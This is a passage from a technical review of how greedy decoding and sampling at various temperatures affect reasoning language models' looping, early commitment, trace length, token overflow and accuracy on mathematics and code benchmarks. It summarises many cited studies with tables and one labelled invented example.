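Even at a temperature of 0.2, the model eventually leaves the loop, and at 0.5 it rarely stays there long. The last column is the same at every temperature because the five paths always have equal probabilities. The trained model behaved similarly, reaching the goal in 19.83% of its walks at T = 0.2, almost exactly the rate of random guessing.

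Sampling can help more when the model has also learned to try something else after a failure. In another version of the task, the training walks sometimes took a wrong path, reached its end and went back to the start. A model trained on these walks found the goal about 72% of the time at T = 1, whereas a perfect learner would nearly always find it. Its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The real student models also wrote longer traces than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they had mostly stopped looping.

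Pipis and colleagues therefore describe temperature as a stopgap. A higher temperature gives less likely actions a better chance of being sampled, but the model still assigns too little probability to the useful action.

Loops can also arise when the task leaves little for the model to learn incorrectly. In a further version of the task, the training walk chose among the five paths at random, followed one to its end and returned to the root if it was wrong. The correct probability for each path was 0.2, and the trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05. However, these errors tended to persist between visits to the root. The top choice stayed the same in about 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding often repeated a path instead of trying another. It went down its most-used path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

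The model's errors themselves persist from one visit to the next, much as the student in the divisibility problem returned to the same wrong equation. The second-ranked path also stayed the same in about 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it, so the repetition isn't only the model copying its last choice.

With sampling, about 99% of walks reached the goal at every positive temperature tested, and at T = 1 they were no longer than those of a perfect learner. When the training walks were made slightly less likely to repeat a path they had already tried, greedy decoding reached the goal every time without revisiting any path.

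Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In both AIME traces, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first graph task by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. At T = 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root back to the start rose from about 6 to 34. A low temperature may therefore fail to break a loop that has run for some time, even if it would have prevented the loop from starting.

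### Correct answers that greedy decoding misses

Showing that greedy decoding causes harmful early commitment requires evidence that the model settles on an approach early, that the approach is wrong, and that sampled attempts avoid it more often. None of the studies below provides all of this evidence, and only one measured commitment on programming problems.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy decoding hides much of what a model can do. They used GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. For each question, they compared one greedy attempt with 16 attempts sampled at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9. They called a case a collapsed failure if the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right, and a brittle success if the greedy answer was right but fewer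 than 30% of the sampled answers were.

| Model | Greedy answer correct | At least one of 16 correct | Collapsed failures | Brittle successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62% | 73% | 26% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct | 64% | 72% | 21% | 37% |

This comparison allows 16 sampled attempts per problem but only one greedy attempt, so it provides a lot of evidence about pass@16 but little about pass@1. If a model solves a problem in only 10% of its sampled attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is still 81%. When the greedy answer to such a problem is wrong, the problem will usually count as a collapsed failure, even though a single sampled attempt would also fail 90% of the time. On the brittle successes, by contrast, the greedy answer is better than a typical sampled one.

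The table's caption also calls its values "simulated". According to the text, nearly a third of greedy mistakes are collapsed failures in some cases, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill's 15-point improvement on a 33% error rate would require sampling to correct at least 45% of its mistakes overall. Collapsed failures are a useful idea, but these figures are weak evidence of how common they are and don't show when in the trace an attempt went wrong.

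### When a trace settles on an answer

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, measured the timing of commitment more directly. They sampled complete responses at T = 1, cut them at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of their length, and generated eight new continuations from each cut. For Qwen3 models in thinking mode, they defined commitment as the first cut from which at least six of the eight continuations were correct. With thinking mode off, they required seven.

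On HumanEval, this point came after an average of 12% to 15% of the response, compared with 25% to 48% on a set of mathematics problems. Wang and Zhu suggest that a model chooses the algorithm early and spends the rest of the response implementing it.

The definition counts only correct continuations, and the averages cover only problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts, so the result is not evidence that models rush into a wrong approach. The earliest cut was at 10% of the trace, so an average of 12% to 15% means that most problems met the definition at that first cut. For an easy problem, this may only mean that the model could have solved it from the beginning. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored 87.6% with a majority vote over eight fresh attempts, while 89.0% of its continuations from the 10% cut were correct. The first tenth of the trace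 had therefore made little difference to accuracy. The paper gives no such comparison for HumanEval.

The HumanEval results also suggest that a model can start well and still produce a wrong solution. In thinking mode, the 32B model solved 64.6% of the problems when it finished its response normally, and 78.2% when the researchers simulated stopping early and choosing among the continuations. They attribute the difference to bugs that the model introduces after it has found a correct approach. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the stopping signal, as they define it, counts correct continuations, which for code requires running the tests. The responses were sampled at T = 1, so chance may also explain some of the lost solutions.

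A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to measuring commitment to a wrong answer. Wang and Zhu checked how often pairs of continuations from the same cut gave the same answer, correct or not. They separated problems the model had solved at least once from those it had failed in all four complete attempts. The mathematics results are for the 32B model and the science results are for the 8B model, both in thinking mode.

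| Problems | Agreement after 10% | After 30% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, solved at least once (83) | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Mathematics, never solved (17) | 67.1% | 78.7% | 86.9% |
| Science questions, solved at least once (40) | 60.5% | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| Science questions, never solved (10) | 44.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |

On the 17 unsolved mathematics problems, the continuations agreed more as the trace went on, as we would expect if the model gradually settled on a wrong answer. It usually did not settle at the very start. After 10% of the trace, at least six of the eight continuations gave the same answer on only two of the problems. The continuations agreed less on the science questions, although four of the ten unsolved ones reached that level after 10% of the trace.

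These numbers are small. They come from sampled traces, so sampling does not prevent a model from settling on a wrong answer. It is still unknown whether greedy decoding makes this happen earlier or more often. An experiment on code could answer the question by generating greedy and sampled traces for the same contest problems and labelling the algorithm each trace pursues at every cut.

### Where randomness helps

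If greedy decoding does harm by fixing the approach, the harm should come from the few tokens where the model has a real choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested a version of this idea. They generated more than a million tokens with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and measured uncertainty at each step by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. About half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the top token had a probability of roughly 99.9% or more. At these steps, greedy decoding and ordinary sampling nearly always pick the same token.

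The researchers called the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, those above 0.672, forking tokens. These were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which begin a new step or change its direction. The choice between "sort", "hash" and "scan" in the opening example has an entropy of about 0.90 at T = 1, so it would also count as a forking token.

Wang and colleagues then set separate temperatures for forking tokens and all other tokens, varying one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense. This supports the view that randomness helps at a minority of steps and does harm at most others.

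However, the experiment does not separate wrong approaches from loops. With a very low temperature at forking tokens, a model might keep choosing "wait" and repeating the same step, which would lower its score even if it had not committed to a wrong approach. The researchers report scores but not how often the model looped. Elsewhere in the paper, they tested models on LiveCodeBench, but that result concerns which tokens to use in training, not decoding.

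*Sample Smart, Not Hard* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In that paper, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a rule, Greedy-Threshold, that samples normally but takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3, so the model samples less when it is most unsure. They argue that a low top probability often means the model doesn't know how to continue, in which case a random draw is likely to pick a bad token.

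To test this, they allowed sampling only at steps where the top token's probability fell within a certain range and used greedy decoding everywhere else. They then took a majority vote over many attempts. Sampling only at the least certain steps did not improve accuracy and added few new answers. The largest improvements came from sampling where the top token's probability was between 0.3 and 0.6.

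They also compared complete decoding rules on GSM8K and two sets of general questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 attempts by a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Calibrated-ε, another of their rules, removes tokens that are unlikely to be correct, based on an earlier test on text with known continuations.

| Decoding rule | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard |
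|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 38.6% | 17.3% | 16.2% |
| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Min-p | 46.6% | 18.6% | 31.7% |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1% | 18.6% | 32.0% |

Greedy-Threshold improved on plain sampling by one to three points. Min-p improved on plain sampling by much more on two of the three benchmarks and nearly matched Calibrated-ε. Most of the gain therefore came from removing unlikely tokens at every step, and the special treatment of uncertain steps added little. The model was also very small and the questions fairly short, so the result may not carry over to a large reasoning model.

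The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they use different thresholds. If the top token has a probability below 0.3, at least four tokens must share the probability, and the entropy must be above 1.3. Every step at which Greedy-Threshold stops sampling would therefore count as a forking token for Wang and colleagues. But Greedy-Threshold still samples at some forking tokens, such as an even choice between two methods, where the top token has a probability of 0.5. That choice is also within the range where Li, Su and colleagues found sampling most useful. Both sets of results fit the reading that randomness helps when a model has two or three plausible ways to continue and stops helping when the probability is spread over many weak ones.

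Neither paper tested this on programs, but Wang and colleagues found fragments of source code among the lowest-entropy tokens in their AIME traces. If code also has low entropy when a model writes a full program, the decoding rule will matter mainly in the reasoning before the code.

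## Measurements of trace length: when greedy traces are shorter and when they are longer

Greedy decoding could make a trace shorter or longer. It could shorten the trace by keeping the model on one approach, with fewer detours, or lengthen it by sending the model into a loop that continues until the token budget runs out. The common claim that greedy traces are shorter accounts for only the first effect. Testing the claim requires running the same model on the same problems with greedy decoding and with sampling, then comparing trace lengths, which few studies have done.

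### Paired measurements

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used greedy decoding for their main experiments and then checked two set-ups with sampling. One was Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, on competition mathematics (MATH). The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a reasoning model, on ProsQA, a set of questions that require planning a route through a graph. On 60 problems in each set-up, they compared a greedy attempt with three attempts sampled at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

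Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*. They studied Qwen3 models quantized from 16 bits per weight to 2. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The token budget was about 32,000. They don't name the task in their temperature test, but the accuracies at T = 0.6 match their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

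| Model and task | Decoding | Accuracy | Average length | Traces with loops | Traces at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | greedy | 66.7% | 2,043 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | T = 0.6 | 60.0% | 2,445 | – | – |
| R1-Distill 7B, ProsQA | greedy | 95.0% | 2,800 | – | – |
| R1-Distill 7B, ProsQA | T = 0.6 | 97.2% | 2,724 | – | – |
| 2-bit Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | greedy | 60.6% | 10,248 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
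| 2-bit Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | T = 0.6 | 65.0% | 7,325 | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| 2-bit Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | greedy | 16.0% | 30,140 | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| 2-bit Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | T = 0.6 | 17.2% | 28,814 | 90.2% | 93.4% |

The lengths for the Qwen3 models are in tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues give no unit for theirs, so those lengths are comparable only within a pair.

Llama is the only model in the table whose greedy traces were clearly shorter, by 16%. It is not a reasoning model, and its greedy answers were more accurate, which contradicts the common claim that greedy decoding lowers accuracy. The accuracy difference is four problems out of 60, though, and could easily be chance.

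For R1-Distill 7B, the greedy traces were 3% longer, a negligible difference. The model solved nearly all of these questions, so it may rarely have gotten stuck. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, the same model looped in 49% of its greedy responses to AIME problems, so a paired measurement on those problems might give a quite different result.

With greedy decoding, the 2-bit Qwen3-32B produced traces 40% longer than with sampling, and twice as many reached the limit. Its accuracy was also 4.4 points lower, or 22 problems out of 500, in a single run. This is the best evidence in the table that greedy decoding can lengthen traces. However, quantization had already damaged the model, which scores 93.0% at full precision, and made it more prone to loops. The 8B model was so badly damaged that it looped almost every time with either decoding rule.

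### A model that drifts away from its training traces

In these comparisons, nobody knows how long a trace should be. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) by generating the training traces with an algorithm. They trained a small model (28.5 million parameters) from scratch to find the path through a graph with the lowest total weight. Each step of a trace contains a partial path and its weight, and the model gives the complete path at the end.

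In one version of the task, the algorithm ignored each step with probability one half and had to repeat it later. The training traces therefore contained a lot of random repetition, and they averaged 65 steps. The trained model behaved as follows:

| Temperature | Average steps | Cheapest path found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 175 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 94 | 76% |
| 1 | 74 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 71 | 60% |
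| 2 | 65 | 19% |

Greedy traces were about three and a half times as long as the training traces. Alberghi and colleagues observe that the model seems to get stuck repeating itself. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar effect in their graph task, where occasional jumps back became constant under greedy decoding.

The bottom row shows why a trace shouldn't be judged by its length. At T = 2, the average trace was exactly as long as in the training data, but the model was about as inaccurate as under greedy decoding.

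The effect was milder when the algorithm explored the graph in random order without deliberate repetition. Greedy traces averaged 62 steps, compared with 43 in training, and the model found the lowest-weight path 82% of the time. Sampling raised this to 87% at best. The model did well with greedy decoding when the training traces came from a depth-first search, which gave it much less randomness to imitate. The drift towards longer traces therefore depends on what the model has learned to imitate. Real reasoning traces, with their many checks and restatements, are more like the random versions, but results from a tiny model trained on an artificial language may not carry over to a large one.

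### Why average lengths mislead

If greedy decoding shortens most traces but makes a few of them endless, a single average may not show either effect. In this invented example, a model attempts ten problems once with greedy decoding and once with sampling, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table gives the trace lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
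|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Greedy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 32 | 32 |

On the first eight problems, the greedy trace is always shorter. On the last two, the model loops until it reaches the limit. The usual summaries disagree about which rule gives longer traces:

| Invented example | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
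| Median, all traces | 6,500 | 8,500 |
| Mean, all traces | 11,200 | 8,600 |
| Mean, finished traces | 6,000 | 8,600 |
| Mean, the eight problems finished under both rules | 6,000 | 7,500 |

Under greedy decoding, eight traces got a little shorter and two never ended. As a result, the median length fell by 2,000 tokens while the mean rose by 2,600, and neither figure alone shows both changes.

The mean also depends on the evaluator's token limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the two looping traces would stop at 16,000 and the greedy mean would be 8,000, which is lower than the mean for sampling. With a limit of 64,000, the greedy mean would be 17,600. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. Similarly, when Alimaskina and colleagues raised a 2-bit model's limit from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 32,000 tokens on difficult science questions, its traces grew much longer but its accuracy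 hardly changed.

For these reasons, an evaluation should report the length of finished traces separately from the share that reached the limit. Comparing finished traces can still mislead. In the invented example, finished traces are on average 2,600 tokens shorter under greedy decoding, but 1,100 of those tokens are due to the two hardest problems being missing from the greedy average. On the problems that the model finished under both rules, greedy traces are 1,500 tokens shorter.

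The finished traces of the 2-bit Qwen3-32B may also have been shorter under greedy decoding, even though the greedy mean over all traces was 40% higher. If its traces at the limit contained 30,000 tokens of reasoning on average, the finished traces would average about 3,200 tokens with greedy decoding and about 3,900 with sampling. (For the 8B model, the published figures imply an average of no more than about 30,800 tokens at the limit.) This calculation is rough, and greedy decoding probably hit the limit on more of the hard problems, which would make its finished traces look shorter.

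Alimaskina and colleagues report a case in which the mean and median length moved in opposite directions, although the cause was quantization, not the decoding rule. On three easy benchmarks, quantizing Qwen3-32B to 2 bits lowered the median from 689 to 492 tokens and raised the mean from 861 to 1,027.

### Overflow on code benchmarks

None of the paired measurements involves writing programs. The most detailed data on trace length for code are in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, for which Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) of King's College London tested seven open reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The others were Llama-R1-8B (a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), OLMo3-7B, and two NVIDIA models, OpenReason-7B for general reasoning and CodeReason-7B for code. Each model made one greedy attempt at every task, with a budget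 of 32,000 tokens.

Two of the six settings came from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which the model reads a short Python function and predicts either its output or an input that would produce a given output.

| Setting | Tasks | Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) | 542 | rare for most models, but 27.7% for OpenReason-7B |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | generally lower than on the contest problems |
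| LiveCodeBench, versions 5 and 6 | 342 | substantial for several models |
| CodeContests | 165 | substantial for several models |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 800 | low for most models |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 800 | high for Llama-R1-8B, OpenReason-7B and CodeReason-7B |

More than half of the attempts overflowed for several model-benchmark combinations. Predicting an input caused many overflows even though the answer takes very few tokens, so answer length cannot be the main reason. That task requires working backwards from a result, which can involve much trial and error. Larger Qwen3 models overflowed far less often, and the 32B model almost never overflowed on EvalPlus, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval.

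Twist and colleagues also searched every trace for loops. They counted a loop when the trace ended in a repeating passage of at least 2,000 characters, with at least three complete repetitions. By this test, 94% of the overflows contained a loop. The share was 62% for OLMo3-7B and between 85% and 100% for every other model. Like the strict test of Pipis and colleagues, this one misses reworded loops, so the true share may be higher.

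However, 99% of the attempts that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer contained no detected loop. Long reasoning could also be worth the extra tokens. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests. For OLMo3-7B, which overflowed more often, turning reasoning off gave similar or better results on several benchmarks.

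The study's most informative experiment limited how long the models could reason. If a model was still reasoning after a set number of tokens, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model wrote its program with the remaining tokens. The cut-offs ranged from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. With a moderate cut-off, CodeReason-7B improved by almost 20 points on average over the six settings. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also did better than with unrestricted reasoning, while OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. For Llama-R1-8B, the number of tokens used per correct answer fell from roughly 300,000 to 61,000.

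Many of the failed attempts had therefore come close enough to a solution that the model could write a correct program once it was made to stop reasoning. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best cut-off after seeing the results. Prompting for brevity was less reliable. One prompt cut the average overflow of Qwen3-8B from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by at least 17 points. Every prompt they tried made OpenReason-7B overflow more.

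Since all of these attempts used greedy decoding, the study can't show that greedy decoding caused the overflows. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that other decoding rules might change both the looping and the length. The loops make greedy decoding a plausible cause, but sampling had uneven effects on the two quantized Qwen3 models. It halved the share of traces at the limit for the 32B model and barely reduced it for the 8B model. Running the same seven models at T = 0.6 would show how much sampling reduces their overflows, if at all.

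Forcing an answer at the length limit, in both greedy and sampled attempts on code, could also show how much of any accuracy gap is due to overflow rather than worse reasoning. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports that a small distilled model (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) scored 61.7% on a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at T = 0.6, and it attributes the gap to loops and the length limit. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, appeared to improve this model by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, the change was between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from finishing more often.

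### When the budget is too short for either rule

A model can also run out of tokens because the budget is too small for ordinary reasoning, and sampling seems to help little in that case. In a pilot test for *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for each of 200 school mathematics problems. At T = 0.7 it finished none of the traces and scored 5.0%, compared with 18.0% under greedy decoding. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared greedy decoding with the developers' recommended sampling settings for two small models under a similarly tight limit. The share of cut-off traces changed by at most 2.3 percentage points in ten of the twelve comparisons, and rose by nearly 10 points with sampling in each of the other two.

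Overflow can almost disappear with stronger models and a very large token limit. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three models with a limit of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 reached it. At least 25 of those ended in exact repetition. The paper compared models rather than decoding rules, but its results suggest that the high overflow rates measured at King's College London are partly due to the small size of the models.

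### Short traces are often the better ones

Even if greedy decoding shortens the traces that finish, the model has not necessarily settled on an approach too soon. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 90 competition mathematics problems from three reasoning models, at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95. They compared three responses for each problem: the one with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of each choice, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets.

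| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |

The shortest traces were more accurate than random ones in seven of the nine combinations of model and contest, and the longest were the least accurate in all nine. Hassid and colleagues excluded traces that had not finished within the limit, so unfinished traces don't explain the difference.

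Short traces are less likely to come mainly from hasty commitment to a wrong approach, which should have produced the opposite order, than from a first approach that works. Traces probably grow when the model runs into trouble and has to start again. Length would then be a symptom of difficulty, and cutting a long trace short would not necessarily make its answer correct.

The experiment had no greedy attempts, and the shortest of 20 sampled traces differs from a greedy trace. A sampled trace can be the shortest because that attempt happened to find a good approach, while greedy decoding follows a single approach, whether or not it is good. A short greedy trace could therefore come from a direct solution or a premature one.

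Length is also a weaker clue to correctness on hard problems. Hassid and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. On the easiest third, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens and its incorrect ones 13,700. On the hardest third, where a wrong first approach is probably most common, correct traces averaged 14,400 tokens and incorrect ones 15,800.

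## Direct comparisons of greedy and sampled accuracy on code tasks

Few studies have run the same model on the same code tasks with both greedy decoding and sampling, and most of those that did used models that don't reason at length. Such models usually lose little or no accuracy under greedy decoding. There is little direct evidence for reasoning models, and the best indirect evidence comes from low temperatures and from a truncation rule that behaves almost like greedy decoding.

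Roush and colleagues tested both greedy decoding and sampling on LiveCodeBench, but they show the greedy result only as a line in a chart. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had reasoning models write programs that build 3D objects. *EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made 13 models alternate between writing programs and summarising them. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared five chat models on BigCodeBench. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find the files that a bug report concerns.

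| Source | Model | Reasons at length | Task | Greedy | Sampled | Attempts per task | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roush and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | yes | LiveCodeBench, version 6 | chart only | 62.0% (T = 0.6, top-p 0.95) | 2 sampled | paired tests, sampling rules only |
| Roush and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | yes | LiveCodeBench, version 6 | chart only | 52.0% (T = 0.6, top-p 0.95) | 2 sampled | paired tests, sampling rules only |
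| *3DCodeBench* | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro | yes | code for 3D objects | no clear difference | T = 0.7 and 1 | 3 | standard deviation |
| Fang and colleagues | 13 models, including o3-mini and o4-mini | mostly no | repeated MBPP+ tasks | 6.38 rounds | 6.37 rounds | 5 runs | none given |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | BigCodeBench | 55.88% | 55.70% (T = 1) | 1 | none given |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues | GPT-4o | no | BigCodeBench | 56.58% | 56.75% (T = 1) | 1 | none given |
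| Chen, Qi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | BigCodeBench | 63.33% | 63.51% (T = 1) | 1 | none given |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues | Grok 3 | no | BigCodeBench | 57.63% | 57.63% (T = 1) | 1 | none given |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | no | BigCodeBench | 56.58% | 56.67% (T = 0.7) | 1 | none given |
| NS and colleagues | SuperScout-7B | works in many steps | finding files | 11.0% | 30.6% (T = 0.9) | 1 | none given |

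### Reasoning models on contest problems

Roush and colleagues gave two Qwen models 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with two attempts at each and a budget of about 32,000 tokens. Besides top-p and min-p, they tested some less common truncation rules. One of them, top-nσ, keeps every token whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the highest logit (they used n = 1). Another, P-less, keeps token i only if

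$$p_i \ge \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token.

| Rule | Qwen3.8-27B, T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | Qwen3.6-27B, T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 62.0% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 52.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 49.4% | 51.1% | 48.6% |
| Top-nσ | 63.4% | 63.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 51.4% | 50.3% |
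| P-less | 62.0% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

For Qwen3.8-27B, the rules drew apart only at T = 1.3, where top-p lost about 10 points and the others lost nothing.

The text describes greedy decoding as the worst option on mathematics problems but doesn't say this about code. P-less can serve as a rough substitute for the missing greedy figure on code. When a model has only two possible next tokens, P-less removes the less likely one unless they are exactly tied. With "sort", "hash" and "scan" from the opening example, the threshold at T = 1 is 0.583² + 0.320² + 0.096², or about 0.45, so only "sort" survives and P-less chooses the same token as greedy decoding. In a test on long fiction, P-less left a single token at 93% of steps at T = 1, compared with 46% for top-p at 0.9.

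The mathematics results support this use of P-less. Roush and colleagues tested six models on problems from the AIME and HMMT contests, and four models on AIME and the hardest MATH-500 problems.

| Decoding | AIME and HMMT | AIME and hard MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.6% | 42.1% |
| P-less, T = 0.6 | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| P-less, T = 1.3 | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Top-nσ, T = 0.6 | 41.2% | 57.4% |
| Top-p 0.95, T = 0.6 | 42.4% | 57.2% |

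At T = 0.6, P-less scored within 1.5 points of greedy decoding on both sets, while top-p scored 12 to 15 points higher than greedy. P-less becomes less strict as the temperature rises, and its scores moved towards those of ordinary sampling.

If P-less also tracks greedy decoding on code, greedy decoding would leave Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy roughly unchanged and lower Qwen3.6-27B's by roughly 6 points at T = 0.6. This estimate is rough because most models in the mathematics tests had far fewer than 27 billion parameters. The 6-point gap between P-less and top-p is itself unlikely to be due to chance. In 48 of the paired attempts, only one of the two rules succeeded, and in 34 of those it was top-p.

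The two Qwen models differ in how often they finish. Qwen3.6-27B ran out of tokens in 44% to 53% of its attempts across all decoding rules and temperatures, so at most 56% finished under any setting. Under the best setting, 52.9% of attempts passed, which means at least 94% of the finished programs were correct. The model's score therefore mostly measures how often it finishes reasoning before running out of tokens, and loops alone could lower it.

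Loops also explain most of the accuracy loss from greedy decoding in mathematics. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy traces ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% under top-nσ. Assuming that looping traces give no answer, at least 61% of the greedy traces that didn't loop were correct on AIME and HMMT, and at least 84% on the other set. The same calculation for top-nσ at T = 0.6 gives at most 52% and 73%. Greedy decoding looks better here partly because its loops probably excluded many of the hardest problems. Still, these figures don't suggest that the greedy traces that finished were unusually likely to follow a wrong approach.

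### Temperatures close to zero

A larger set of results covers temperatures near greedy decoding but not greedy decoding itself. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) converted LiveCodeBench problems so that models could solve them in twelve programming languages. It tested 24 models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, averaging pass@1 over ten runs. A temperature of 0.2 is fairly close to greedy decoding, since a model sampling at 0.2 would pick "sort" in about 95% of attempts in the opening example.

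The table gives their Python results on problems released between February and May 2025. The figures after ± give the spread across runs.

| Model | Reasons at length | T = 0.2 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 39.4% ± 7.3 | 45.9% ± 2.8 | 47.6% ± 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 46.3% ± 5.9 | 50.5% ± 2.5 | 50.8% ± 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 57.6% ± 4.0 | 58.6% ± 2.7 | 59.0% ± 3.2 |
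| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | yes | 74.0% ± 3.7 | 74.0% ± 2.5 | 73.7% ± 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | yes | 66.3% ± 2.0 | 66.6% ± 2.6 | 59.8% ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | no | 36.6% ± 2.5 | 36.0% ± 2.0 | 36.6% ± 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 27.5% ± 0.8 | 27.4% ± 2.6 | 26.9% ± 2.2 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 8 points between T = 0.2 and T = 1. Pipis and colleagues found that this model looped in 37% of its greedy responses to AIME problems, so a low temperature may well cause loops on contest code too. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which NVIDIA trained on reasoning about code, gained 7.5 points. Average accuracy over all twelve languages rose by less, from 22.0% to 25.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 33.9% to 37.8% for Qwen3-8B.

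The strongest models gained nothing from higher temperatures. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored nearly the same at every temperature, and gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort fell slightly, from 71.1% to 69.1%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was stable up to T = 0.6 and then lost nearly 7 points. Its average over the twelve languages also fell, from 63.0% to 58.0%. Moving every model from T = 0.2 to T = 1 would therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

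The weaker reasoning models' losses at T = 0.2 suggest that they would do at least as badly with greedy decoding, since loops usually become more common as the temperature approaches zero. But these figures don't establish how large the greedy loss would be, because an attempt at T = 0.2 can still escape a loop by chance.

### Longer reasoning without a lower score

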